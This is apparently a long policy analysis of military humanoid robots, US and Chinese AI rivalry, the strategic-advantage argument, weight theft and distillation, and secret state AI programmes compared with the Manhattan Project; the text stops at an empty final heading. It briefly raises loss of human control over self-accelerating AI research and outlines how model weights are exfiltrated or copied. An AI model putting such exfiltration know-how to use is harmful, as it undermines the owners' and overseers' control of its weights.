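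PLA publications describe more ambitious uses for humanoids than the purchases suggest. A July 2025 article in PLA Daily, the armed forces' official newspaper, argued that humanoids could move from a supporting role in combat to a primary one. In December 2025 the PLA command responsible for Taiwan released an AI-generated montage of robots, including humanoids, overwhelming the island's defences. In August 2026, two days after a Beijing tournament where humanoids boxed, danced and stumbled, PLA Daily urged researchers to move the technology to military training grounds faster.

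Wang Yonghua of the Academy of Military Sciences was more careful, writing in November 2025 that humanoids still had unsolved problems in movement, perception and intelligence, and that wide military use would also require lower costs and mass production. His article is more useful than the montage for judging how close such robots are to wide military use, because outsiders can check at least whether costs have fallen and mass production has begun.

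### Norinco's robots and the person in the suit

Norinco, a state-owned arms manufacturer, exhibited a full-size humanoid called Fuxi at a conference in August 2026. The company says Fuxi can patrol, scout in any weather and work in dangerous places. It says the robot can also identify people and raise an alarm on sentry duty, and that several Fuxis can work in formation (People's Daily Online, *NORINCO to debut Fuxi special-purpose humanoid robot*, 2026). The Aviation Industry Corporation of China showed its own humanoid, Fengxing-001, at the same conference (People's Daily Online, *Chinese firms showcase robots' potential in aviation, security and military applications*, 2026).

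Norinco also sells a remote-operation system for humanoids weighing about 90 kilograms. Sensors on the operator's body record each movement, and software adapts it to the robot's different limbs and weight. A controller then adjusts the robot's whole body so it can copy the movement without falling over. The PLA has demonstrated a similar system to army cadets in Nanjing, according to NextGen Defense.

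Many robotics experts told Baptista that the biggest challenge with humanoids is getting the robot to make every decision itself. Remote operation removes that need, because a person understands the scene and decides what to do while the robot takes the physical risk. The army still needs an operator for each robot, so remote operation saves lives but not much labour. It also needs a communication link, which an enemy may jam or trace. Recordings of the operators' movements could later help to train a more autonomous robot, in the same way that laboratories train household robots.

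In early December 2026, Chinese state television broadcast footage of a Norinco humanoid at a weapons testing ground. The robot crawled, placed a dummy demolition charge and waved three four-legged "robot wolves" forward. Global Times' *China unveils humanoid robot soldier, showcases human-machine combat integration* reports that the machines coordinate through a communications node on the humanoid, over links that include optical fibre and 5G, so the wave was probably staged for the broadcast. In another scene, a reporter put on a motion-tracking device and a humanoid beside her copied her movements.

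A Norinco spokesman said the robot could navigate and patrol by itself. La Nouvelle Tribune's *La Chine dévoile un robot soldat humanoïde qui dirige des chiens-robots* (2026) notes that nobody has independently verified this. The Chinese military commentator Song Zhongping told Global Times that, judging by the video, the robot still needed human control to avoid obstacles. His doubt is believable because Global Times, a state newspaper, has little reason to play down a Chinese robot. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *China unveils humanoid military robot ahead of Zhuhai air show*, said it was unclear whether any operational unit had such machines.

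Four-legged robots are closer to regular use. Chinese television showed the "wolves" in an exercise by the PLA's 76th Group Army in July 2025, and HuffPost Greece's *Κίνα* reports that soldiers of the 73rd Group Army used similar machines to search areas in February 2026. In October 2024, USCC's *Humanoid Robots*, a paper from a US congressional commission on China, had already mentioned tests of robot dogs with rifles on their backs.

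### The US Army's competition

The US armed forces set up a joint group on humanoids in December 2023, and in August 2025 the Army opened the xTechHumanoid competition. It offered up to $490,000 in prizes and up to $1.25 million in later contracts (Hepburn, 2025, *xTechHumanoid competition militarizes humanoid technology for Soldiers*). Baptista lists possible missions, including reconnaissance, clearing obstacles, handling hazardous materials, and attack and defence in cities.

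The Army received 103 proposals and chose ten finalists. Nine of them demonstrated their work at a Marine Corps base in Virginia on 9 and 10 September 2026 (Kent, *How Robotics Competition Champions are Shaping the Future of Military Tech*). Of the five winners, only IHMC Robotics, part of a Florida research institute, brought a complete humanoid. Two others worked on power supplies, one on touch-sensitive fingertips and one on software that turns a commander's intent into robot actions.

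The IHMC robot, Alex, walked through a field on voice commands, then through woods and over gravel under remote control. It dug with a small shovel but failed to get the earth into a bucket. Military Times' *US Army competition explores military uses for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that Alex eventually collapsed and was taken away on a gurney. IHMC researcher Robert Griffin said that each of the Army's requirements exceeded current technology. The table lists his example beside the developer's figures for Alex, from 24 Канал's *Військові гуманоїди виходять із лабораторій*.

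| | Griffin's example of what no robot can do | Alex |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 28 miles an hour (45 km/h) | Over 1.5 metres a second (5.4 km/h) |
| Load | 50 pounds (23 kg) | Over 15 kg |
| Endurance | 24 hours | Over 2 hours |

No soldier could meet the requirements either, since 28 miles an hour is roughly Usain Bolt's top speed. The Army's chief technology officer described the competition as a way of surveying the industry, so the Army may have made the list demanding on purpose. Even so, Alex would need about twelve times its present endurance to work for a day without recharging.

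The Army has put more money into self-driving vehicles. In 2025 it awarded three companies $15.5 million to fit autonomous driving systems to infantry vehicles, according to Military Times' *Army picks 3 startups to fast-track self-driving squad vehicle* (2025). That is about nine times the humanoid competition's prizes and follow-on fund combined. The Army had cancelled plans to buy purpose-built robotic combat vehicles and turned to software that could drive many types of vehicle. Software for wheeled vehicles is also hard to develop. After tests on trails and rough roads in 2024, the general then in charge of the Army's ground combat programmes said that the industry was "nowhere near where people think" in off-road autonomy.

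One of the firms, Scout AI (2025), says that it demonstrated a vision-language-action model driving an unmanned ground vehicle at an Army event in Texas. The household robots use the same broad type of model, but driving a vehicle doesn't require controlling fingers or keeping balance. MeriTalk's *Army Picks 20 Teams for Autonomous Tech Push* reports that the Army chose Scout AI and 19 other teams from that event to work with its units from January 2026 to July 2027. American soldiers may therefore get learning robots on wheels well before they get humanoids.

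### Wheels, tracks and legs in Ukraine

In Ukraine, ground robots carry supplies to the front and bring back the wounded. Wheels and tracks suit these jobs because the work is mainly carrying weight across the ground, and a loaded vehicle can stand still without using power to stay upright, while a humanoid continually uses energy to balance.

A short calculation shows how much harder balance is on two legs. A machine begins to fall when its centre of mass moves beyond the edge of its base. If the centre of mass is at height *h* and a horizontal distance *b* from that edge, the machine tips at an angle of

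arctan(b ÷ h)

A standing humanoid tips over more easily than a tracked robot. For illustration, a tracked robot whose centre of mass is 0.3 metres high and 0.4 metres from the edge of its tracks can lean 53 degrees before it tips. A humanoid whose centre of mass is 0.9 metres high and 0.12 metres behind its toes can lean less than 8 degrees. The humanoid can recover its balance by taking a step, but this requires quick sensing, power and working motors, so it falls over if its battery dies, whereas the tracked robot stops where it is.

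Another weakness is that a humanoid needs about 20 motors to move, and even a minor fault can disable the robot, according to *В Україну відправили двох гуманоїдних роботів Phantom*, bzh.life's summary of a TIME article. Juo-Min Chou, a researcher at a Taiwanese defence institute, told Baptista that four-legged, tracked or wheeled robots would generally be cheaper and easier to deploy in large numbers for simple scouting and supply work. She sees a role for humanoids in buildings, tunnels and ships, where one machine may have to climb and use its hands.

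The American company Foundation Future Industries sent two of its Phantom MK-1 humanoids to Ukraine in February 2026 for supply and reconnaissance trials. The trials exposed weaknesses in the design, according to DonanımHaber's *Savaş alanında yeni dönem*, and the company has made the next model resistant to water and dust and better able to survive a fall. DonanımHaber puts the MK-1's load at 25 to 30 kilograms, while Hindustan Times' *Forget Robot Workers, This Company Wants to Build Soldiers* puts it at 40.

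Other claims about Foundation are also uncertain. The company says it has $24 million in Pentagon contracts and has deployed about ten robots, including some with the US Air Force. *SoMa Robotics Startup Pivots from Factories to Battlefields* (Focal News, 2026) reports that federal records and experts contradict the company's claims about contracts and battlefield use. But Focal News is a small local site, so its report alone is not enough to dismiss the contracts. Even if those claims are true, the trial in Ukraine involves only two robots, far too few to be a force of humanoid soldiers.

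### Dependence on foreign robots

Unarmed civilian robots can also create a security problem. If most robots in a country's homes and factories come from a rival, the rival might spy through them, disable them or stop supplying them.

American public money helped to create this dependence. Baptista notes an earlier Reuters finding that Unitree, a leading Chinese manufacturer, based its best-selling robot dogs on innovations that the US military had funded. Published figures for China's share of the humanoid market range from 85 to 95 per cent, partly because they measure different things.

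| Source | China's share | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| BofA Global Research, cited by Baptista | About 95 per cent | Humanoids shipped worldwide in 2025 |
| MERICS | About 90 per cent | Humanoids produced in 2025 |
| Punto Informatico | 85 per cent | "World market", with no stated basis |

If China made 12,800 humanoids in 2025, as MERICS estimates, the rest of the world made about 1,400 if China's share was 90 per cent, or about 700 if it was 95 per cent. Because these totals are small, the shares could change quickly. Hyundai, the South Korean owner of the American robot maker Boston Dynamics, plans to be able to build 30,000 Atlas humanoids a year, according to La Nouvelle Tribune, which is more than twice China's 2025 output. But such plans often slip. Foundation once aimed to build 10,000 robots by the end of 2026, but its factory can make between 300 and 500 a year.

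Researchers have documented serious flaws in robots already on sale. One set, known as UniPwn, affected several Unitree models, including the G1 humanoid. As The Hacker News' *FCC Blocks New Foreign-Produced Robots and Power Inverters Over Cyber Risks* (2026) explains, an attacker within Bluetooth range could take full control of the robot's computer, and the attack could then spread to nearby robots. A different flaw could let anyone with the right access key control Unitree's older Go1 robot dog over the internet. In early 2026 a researcher found a way to access the cameras, microphones and floor plans of thousands of household robots. These findings show what an intruder could do, but they are not evidence that the Chinese government planted or used the flaws.

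On 28 July 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which authorises communications equipment, added foreign-produced mobile robots to its list of unacceptable security risks. New models now generally cannot get the authorisation needed to import or sell them. The rule covers robots, including many robot vacuum cleaners, that move on the ground, weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), sense their surroundings and connect to a network. *Robotic vacuums may soon be banned. Here’s why* (2026) reports that the FCC's main concerns were that foreign entities could collect sensitive data through the robots' sensors or disrupt supplies at a time of their choosing.

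The US ban on foreign-made humanoid robots applies to every foreign country, although ABC News' *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026) describes China as the main target. It also covers American companies that rely heavily on foreign parts. According to Mondaq's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices To The Covered List*, a robot counts as domestic only if it is made in a US factory and domestic components make up more than 65 per cent of its total component cost. The threshold rises to 75 per cent in 2029. Foundation uses some Chinese parts and is changing its supply chain to comply, although its chief executive doubts that a ban will achieve what the government wants.

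The rule leaves much of the dependence in place. Owners can keep their robots, and shops can keep selling models the FCC has already authorised. The rule doesn't stop federal agencies from buying and using foreign robots. It exempts fixed industrial arms, and China makes more than 40 of those for every humanoid. The Department of War, as the US government now calls the Defense Department, can also approve individual foreign robots. The FCC had already restricted foreign drones and routers just as broadly, according to Mondaq's *FCC Updates Covered List To Include Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices*.

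China's leaders also worry about depending on foreign technology. The USCC reported that they had made it a central goal to rely less on "chokepoint" technologies, meaning imports that another country could cut off. Norinco accordingly advertises that all of Fuxi's technology is Chinese.

### What the law requires of an armed robot

The law of war applies to attacks by robots as it does to any other. Forces must distinguish combatants from civilians and must not attack anyone who is wounded or surrendering. They must also weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. These duties fall on people because courts cannot try a robot.

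Surrender is an especially difficult case. The International Committee of the Red Cross has warned that autonomous weapons may not recognise it reliably, because the signs depend on context and intent. The July 2025 article in PLA Daily discussed letting a robot fire on a person after a human had verified the target. But a soldier who is a lawful target when the operator checks the image may drop his rifle two seconds later, and the robot would then have to notice and hold its fire.

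According to Baptista's summary, US policy requires legal review and realistic testing of autonomous weapons, and requires commanders and operators to exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force. bzh.life, citing TIME, describes a stricter rule under which automated systems may engage only after a human has given permission. "Appropriate judgment" is looser because it could allow a commander to approve an operation and leave the choice of individual targets to the machine. China's defence ministry said in March 2026 that AI-powered weapons should remain under human control, which could mean anything from a person approving each shot to a person being able to switch the robot off.

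The UN secretary-general and the Red Cross want a legal ban on autonomous weapons that operate without "meaningful human control". Griffin, who is building humanoids, told Military Times that nobody with a modicum of ethics would want these robots to make life-or-death decisions, and he pointed out how easily people can confuse or manipulate current AI models. Foundation says it will keep a human in charge of any decision to fire, but its chief executive has said tests with weapons could begin in 2027.

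Remote control keeps a person in charge only while the connection works. If an enemy jams the signal, the robot has to stop or continue without human control. A humanoid that stops in a doorway blocks the soldiers behind it and is easy to capture, so commanders would be under pressure to let it continue.

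## Would the first state to get there keep its lead?

The best American AI models were only months ahead of their closest followers in 2026. That lead would have to grow a great deal before one state could dominate the others. Some strategists think it could grow that much, because software that can do AI research would speed up its own improvement. The result could be what they call a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to prevail over all rivals combined.

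### The argument for a decisive lead

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014), part of a reading guide to the book, gives his definition as advantages "sufficient for complete world domination". Bostrom was thinking of a single project, which might be quite small. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) applies similar reasoning to states. It concerns superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, which is a higher standard than human-equivalent robot software. The first premise of the argument connects human-equivalent software to superintelligence.

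1. Software that can do AI research improves its own successors, so progress speeds up.
2. The state that reaches this stage first pulls further ahead of the others.
3. Its lead gives it weapons, industry or intelligence strong enough to defeat all its rivals combined.
4. The rivals cannot copy the software, build defences or retaliate in time.

If all four premises are true, the first state could impose its will on the rest. The conclusion depends most on the fourth. Faster progress and a wider lead are dangerous mainly because they leave rivals less time, and a state can be far ahead in technology without being safe from retaliation.

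A short lead could become a large one if progress sped up. Suppose capability doubles every *D* months and a rival is *L* months behind. The leader is then ahead by a factor of

2^(L ÷ D)

If AI capability doubles every 12 months, a six-month lead makes the leader about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. Hendrycks and colleagues consider a tenfold speed-up, which would fit a decade of AI development into a year. The doubling time would then fall to 1.2 months, and the same six-month lead would make the leader 32 times as capable. The rival would reach the leader's current level six months later, but by then the leader might have used its advantage.

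Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed a reply to Katja Grace's guide, objects that new technologies usually spread before a small group can exploit them alone. He calculates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. This is a strong objection to a takeover by a start-up, but a weaker one to a takeover by a large state. A country that produces a quarter of the world's output would need only a threefold rise to match all the others combined, if their productivity stayed the same.

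The argument also assumes that the state controls its software. Hendrycks and colleagues think people would probably lose control of AI research that ran by itself at full speed, in which case no state would have won.

### How far ahead the leaders are

Most public measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose weights the developer keeps private. Chinese firms make most of the strongest open-weight models, so the comparison is also a rough guide to the gap between China and the United States. In May 2026 Epoch AI published how far open-weight models had lagged behind closed ones, on average, since January on its Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the lag on a test closer to robotics, in which models reason about 60 photographs of furniture assembly.

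The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking ability with 70 separate tasks and a simulated 32-step attack on a company network (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, July 2026). The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Test | Lag of the best open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General capability | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
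| Furniture assembly | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| 70 cyber tasks | 4 to 5 months | AISI |
| 32-step cyberattack | Almost 7 months | AISI |

The gap in cyber skills was between 6 and 10 months in 2025 and had since narrowed. An earlier Epoch AI analysis put the gap in general capability at three months, so the two measures do not show a consistent trend.

Four months may also be an underestimate. The average gap on the index was 8 points, which Epoch AI compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI took more than eight months to move between them, so the lag looks about twice as long when measured by score.

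Followers may also take longer to match a sudden jump. AISI warns that its figures do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the unusually large gains in hacking ability that two American models made in April 2026. The first evidence suggests that they will find it difficult. The British and American governments jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese firm Moonshot. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Kimi K3 was the best open-weight model yet at developing attacks on a web browser, but was still far behind the leading American models.

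Individual companies rarely stay in front for long. On Epoch AI's scores, Google's Gemini 3 Pro overtook GPT-5 in November 2025, and OpenAI retook the lead in December. Google passed it again in February, and OpenAI returned to first place in March. Some of these differences are under one point, well within the margin of error. But all four changes were between American companies, so the United States would have stayed ahead throughout if it could draw on all its companies.

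All these tests cover only models that outsiders could examine. If a state or company had a much better model and kept it secret, the real gap would be wider than any of these figures.

### Can AI research speed itself up?

AI can greatly help researchers without setting off runaway progress, because later discoveries may be harder to make than earlier ones. Suppose each advance multiplies the speed of research by *m*, but the next advance needs *h* times as much research as the last one did. Each interval between advances is then *h* ÷ *m* times as long as the one before.

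If *m* is 2 and *h* is 1.5, the factor is 0.75. If the first advance takes 12 months, the second takes 9 and the third just under 7. The total never exceeds 48 months (12 ÷ 0.25), however many advances follow, which is the runaway case. If *h* is 2.5, the factor is 1.25 and the advances take 12, 15 and then nearly 19 months. AI doubles the speed of research with each advance in both cases, but progress accelerates only in the first.

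Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human pace. Together the copies could do as much research as a million people, but in the paper's cautious case overall progress is only ten times faster. One reason is that the copies need chips to run experiments, and making more copies does not supply more chips.

The index scores show at most a mild acceleration up to April 2026. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, the best score rose by about 10 points a year. It then rose by about 12 points in the year to GPT-5.5 Pro. More chips or better training methods could explain a difference of that size as easily as AI helping with the research. The index is an indirect test, though, because nobody knows how much research a point represents. If each point takes more work than the last, research could be speeding up a lot even while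 the scores rise steadily.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) predicts that the feedback will become stronger as models do more of the research, and that the country with more chips will gain most from it. Anthropic sells AI models and wants Washington to restrict its Chinese competitors, so it benefits if people believe a lasting American lead is within reach. The prediction may still be right, but the scores don't yet show the runaway progress that the first two premises depend on.

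### How a lead leaks away

Stealing the weights is the quickest way to catch up. A large model's files can run to terabytes, but copying them is trivial for someone with unrestricted access, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). Sending one terabyte over an ordinary connection of 100 megabits a second takes about 22 hours. A robot model the size of π0.7, at 10 gigabytes, takes 13 minutes. If the owner capped outgoing traffic at 1 megabit a second, the terabyte would take three months, giving security staff a much better chance of noticing the theft.

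RAND researchers have defined five levels of security for AI weights. The highest is meant to stop the best national spy agencies, which can put more than 1,000 people on a case. Such an agency's hackers might attack the network while other officers recruit an employee, tamper with hardware before delivery or analyse the building's power use and radio emissions for clues to the model's design. According to AI Frontiers, the necessary defences, including rooms without phones and computers with no outside connection, are tougher than any used in AI research so far.

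Robots are harder to guard than a data centre because some carry the model's weights inside them. An enemy who captured one in working order might be able to extract the software, unless the owner had encrypted it well enough. An army that sent thousands of robots to the front would have to expect to lose a few intact.

A rival can also copy what a model does without getting its weights. In distillation, engineers put large numbers of questions to a strong model and train their own on the answers. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to do this. OpenAI has suggested that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on outputs from OpenAI's o1. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, but the method certainly works. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, told AI Frontiers that nobody has a reliable defence for a model connected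 to the internet. A rival could probably do something similar with a robot it had bought, by recording how the arms responded to thousands of instructions. But distillation requires access to the model, so it would not work on one that a state never let outsiders use.

Published research spreads more slowly but reaches everyone. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), considers how openness about code and science could narrow the gap between competitors. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that open models may help American adversaries keep up in some areas. Robotics already depends heavily on such sharing. Physical Intelligence built π0.7 mostly out of an open-weight Google model, and a Chinese company could have started from the same model.

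People take knowledge with them when they change jobs, even if they never steal a file. By some counts, nearly half of the world's top AI researchers come from China. A secret American project would have to reject many of them or spend months, perhaps years, on background checks. Strict rules could also drive away other researchers. The policy researcher Dean Ball told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would join a start-up instead.

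### What could preserve it

The United States has tried to keep its lead mainly by limiting chip exports. Anthropic cites an analysis which forecasts that the AI chips Huawei makes in 2026 will have 4 per cent of the total computing power of Nvidia's, falling to 2 per cent in 2027. America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI industry if Washington tightened the rules, by another estimate. Under the current rules, Chinese companies still get access to restricted chips. US prosecutors have charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, and Chinese companies reportedly train models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres, which is legal because the law restricts selling chips but not using them remotely.

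Chinese developers have fewer chips, but their models are not far behind. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while Kimi K2.5, another Moonshot model, took 5.8 × 10²⁴, about one-eleventh as much. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 to GPT-5's 150. Epoch labels the GPT-5 figure speculative, but even if it is several times too high, Kimi K2.5 took less compute. Followers can skip the experiments that failed, and some may save more compute through distillation.

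Having more chips is a better safeguard after a theft, because the thief still needs chips to run the stolen weights. A state with one-eleventh of the chips would get roughly one-eleventh of the workers. On the lower estimate, 100,000 chips could fill 1.3 million software posts, so one-eleventh as many could fill about 120,000.

Anthropic thinks tighter controls and action against distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. At the past year's pace, 24 months is about 24 points on Epoch's index, the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. GPT-5 is much more useful than GPT-4, but it did not give the United States mastery over countries that had nothing better than GPT-4. A lead of the same length would matter more if research sped up, or if the leader's systems made possible a military breakthrough that its rivals' systems did not.

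Secrecy would block distillation and slow the spread of ideas, though a state that hides its software also has fewer chances to use it. The value of a lead also depends on how quickly the armed forces adopt the software. Anthropic claims that a government could field a new military capability within weeks. That may be true of a tool for finding software flaws, but it is hard to believe of changes across an army, where even settling on a fitness test has taken twelve years. An article from the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's finding that general technologies such as electricity take years or decades to spread. Anthropic generally treats model quality as the most important factor, but it accepts that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster.

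### Nuclear weapons and the limits of a lead

Nuclear deterrence is the strongest reason to doubt that even a large lead would be decisive. A country with a few nuclear-armed submarines that an attacker cannot find can retaliate without matching the attacker's AI or inventing anything new, so premise 4 fails.

The early nuclear age is a useful comparison. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the first Soviet test in 1949, but it did not dominate the world. This shows that a four-year monopoly on the most powerful weapon in history may not be enough for dominance. A monopoly might still be decisive in other circumstances, since the American stockpile was small at first and the country's leaders chose not to attack.

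Hendrycks and colleagues divide military dominance into two kinds. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could defeat others with cyberweapons or advanced drones but would still fear nuclear retaliation. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would no longer have to fear retaliation, and only this kind of dominance is a decisive strategic advantage in the full sense. Subnuclear dominance could still let a state win a conventional war or bully a neighbour that has no nuclear weapons, which is reason enough for governments to want it.

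The reply to the nuclear objection is that AI could expose those submarines, for example by detecting their wakes or slight changes in water temperature. Hendrycks and colleagues say a state might also gain a strategic monopoly by tracking mobile missile launchers on land, or by building defences that could shoot down any missiles that survived a first strike.

The same software would help the side that is hiding. The Modern War Institute article suggests fleets of underwater drones that imitate the sound and movement of a missile submarine, along with false images fed into an enemy's satellite data. Suppose a country has 10 submarines and 90 decoys that an attacker cannot tell apart from them, and the attacker can destroy 50 of the 100 targets. The chance of destroying all 10 submarines is

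(50/100) × (49/99) × … × (41/91) ≈ 0.0006

or about 1 in 1,700. If better AI let the attacker recognise 50 of the decoys, it could destroy every remaining target and the defence would fail. The balance could shift with each improvement in sensors or decoys, and the article expects any advantage to be brief and hard to measure while it lasts.

That uncertainty favours the defender. An attacker cannot rehearse destroying a whole nuclear arsenal, and it would lose cities if it made a mistake. The reply shows that deterrence might not last forever, but none of the lags measured in 2026 suggests that anyone is close to defeating it.

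### If a rival makes most of the robots

A lead in software gives a country less of an advantage in physical work if another country has most of the robots. In 2025 China made about nine humanoid robots for every one made elsewhere, so a leader relying on robots made outside China would have to get about nine times as much work out of each one to match China's output.

Better software could do that on long jobs, because small differences in reliability multiply. Suppose the leader's robots complete each step of a job 80 per cent of the time and the rival's 60 per cent, with nobody to correct mistakes. On a single step the leader's robots are only a third more productive. Over *n* steps their advantage is

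(0.8 ÷ 0.6)ⁿ

which passes nine at the eighth step. The leader would do better on an eight-step repair, while the rival would get far more done in a warehouse where each robot moves one box at a time. People can also step in when a robot fails, which helps the less reliable side more.

A lead in software would not last as long as a lead in robot production. If the rival's software is seven months behind, its robots will reach 80 per cent seven months later, and recordings from its larger fleet might shorten that lag. To use robots in shipyards or at the front, the state with better software would need either a supply of robots that its rival does not control or a software lead long enough to build up that supply.

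## Why might a state keep such a programme secret?

A lead of a few months is more useful if rivals don't know about it. A government that announced human-equivalent robot software would give other countries a reason to steal it, sabotage it or prepare defences against it. Public evidence does not show that any state has a secret programme for human-level AI or robots. But states have hidden large technical projects before, and China was apparently hiding one in Shenzhen until December 2025.

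### What a state can hide

A state might hide a project's existence, or run the project openly and hide how capable the results are. It might also secretly adapt a well-known model, often an open-weight one, for its armed forces.

| What the state hides | What outsiders can still see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The whole project | Very little at first | The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs |
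| How capable the software is | The laboratory, its staff and its older models | A company's best model in the months before release |
| A military version of a known model | The original model | Chinese models on the PLA's isolated networks |

The most plausible secret programme is a military version of a company's existing system, mainly because it would be cheap. The company has already paid for the research and training, so the armed forces need only some chips, their own data and a network with no outside connection.

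There is public evidence that both China and the United States do this. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on Chinese AI models, with a classified annex. According to *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), which summarises parts of the report, the PLA used DeepSeek and Qwen models in cyber training and explored running these and other Chinese models on isolated networks to write software and operate AI agents. Procurement records show that it also sought servers able to run such models for a command system. These records are better evidence of what the PLA wanted than of what its versions can do. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for US agencies that work on classified networks, and said they refused less often than its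 public models when handling classified material.

An adapted model keeps most of the original's weaknesses. If the public version can't insert a plug, a few months of military training data may not fix that. A secret version is therefore likely to outperform the public model at particular tasks, such as finding targets or breaking into networks, and to perform about as well at everything else.

Hidden capability could produce a bigger surprise, and AI companies routinely have some because they need time to test a model and make it cheap enough to sell. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. In November 2022, between those dates, it launched ChatGPT with a weaker model. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and said it would not release anything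 that strong in mathematics for many months.

GPT-4 was released seven months after it was trained, a longer delay than the average lag Epoch AI measured between open-weight and closed models in 2026. Carlos Perez of the American security firm TrustedSec points out in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* that China has unreleased models too, so the true gap could be smaller or larger than it looks.

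A company's own government may not know what the company has either. Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, propose a secured national project on behalf of their company, Gladstone AI. They quote a former researcher who said that the US government "doesn't really know what's going on in the labs". A government that did find out could ask the company to delay a release, and would then have a hidden capability without building its own laboratory.

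Hiding the whole project is the least plausible option for human-equivalent software. The state would need many leading researchers and a large share of its best chips, and their disappearance from ordinary work would be a clue. It would also have to compete with its own companies. Harris and Harris cite a forecast that the largest cloud companies would spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, most of it for AI. Few governments could hide a budget large enough to compete.

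### Reasons to hide it

Fear of sabotage is probably the strongest motive. Harris and Harris warn that China might wait until an American company is close to superintelligence, steal the model and then wreck the company's training runs and buildings. Their plan begins with the United States using some of its security agencies' most powerful capabilities to delay Chinese progress. An American official who believed the warning would want to hide their country's project, and so would a Chinese official who read the plan. If either side expected superintelligence to bring a decisive strategic advantage, it might even consider bombing the other's data centres first.

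A state might keep a programme secret to prevent copying, even when nobody expects an attack. Some of the most valuable secrets in AI are methods rather than files. Harris and Harris say that one expert could pass such a method to another in a ten-minute conversation, saving the listener billions of dollars and months of experiments. Encrypting the weights would not prevent that, so a state that wanted to protect its methods would have to control who talked to whom.

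China has proposed its own controls on AI leaving the country. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* describes a draft list of 23 technologies, including the weights and source code of models above certain performance thresholds. The limits would apply to the core technology of models that are trained on data China considers important to its security and that either have at least 2 trillion weights or rank in the world's top ten. The commerce ministry says the aim is to prevent misuse, such as attacks on infrastructure. The draft exempts open-source technology, so Chinese companies could go on publishing strong models. The House committees argue that China gives models away to make other countries depend on them.

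Surprise matters most for capabilities that an opponent can easily counter once it knows about them. A software flaw is the clearest case, because the victim can repair it within days of learning about it. Robots could produce a different kind of surprise if a state kept better software in reserve for machines it already used openly. It might have 100,000 ordinary robots in its warehouses and ports, all visible to foreign visitors, and could upgrade them without building any new ones.

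Governments may also want to avoid public criticism. In November 2024, an American commission called for a national AGI project. The same day, the journalist Garrison Lovely published *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, which accused the commission of relying on threadbare evidence. For as long as it lasted, secrecy would spare a project this sort of criticism, which voters, legislators and foreign governments would otherwise make at every stage.

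### How the Manhattan Project kept its secret, and from whom

The United States began the Manhattan Project in 1942, partly because it feared that Germany was also building an atomic bomb. The project cost about $2 billion, close to $30 billion in today's money. At its peak it employed about 130,000 people, most of whom did not know what they were making.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, relied on compartmentalisation, telling each person only what their job required. The project enriched uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, produced plutonium at Hanford, Washington, and designed the bomb at Los Alamos, New Mexico. At Oak Ridge, young women kept the needles on control panels within set limits without learning that the machines were separating uranium. Famous physicists travelled under false names, such as Nicholas Baker for Niels Bohr. People at Los Alamos received their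 post through a single box number in Santa Fe. The government also asked newspapers not to mention atomic energy.

The Army hid the Manhattan Project's funding from most of Congress in general budget lines. When Senator Harry Truman's committee on wartime spending began to ask questions in 1943, the secretary of war persuaded him to stop. Truman did not get a full briefing until 25 April 1945, thirteen days after he became president. The secrecy had left him little time to think about the project's most important decision, and less than four months later he had authorised the use of two bombs.

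The secrecy of the Manhattan Project left Japan with no warning of what the atomic bomb could do, but it did not keep the project hidden from the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, another physicist at the laboratory, also passed on secrets. Stalin already knew about the project when Truman hinted at the new weapon to him in July 1945. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was nearly a copy of the American design.

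In 1942 the censorship of American and British research on nuclear fission alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov. He noticed that scientists in both countries had stopped publishing on the subject, concluded that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

The spies did so much damage partly because Los Alamos was more open inside than Groves wanted. Robert Oppenheimer, its director, had insisted on a regular meeting where scientists from different groups could discuss one another's work. This helped them solve design problems faster, but it also let a single physicist learn a great deal about the whole bomb. An AI project would face the same choice between faster work and tighter secrecy, and a spy like Fuchs could copy the finished product as well as describe it.

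### The machine in Shenzhen

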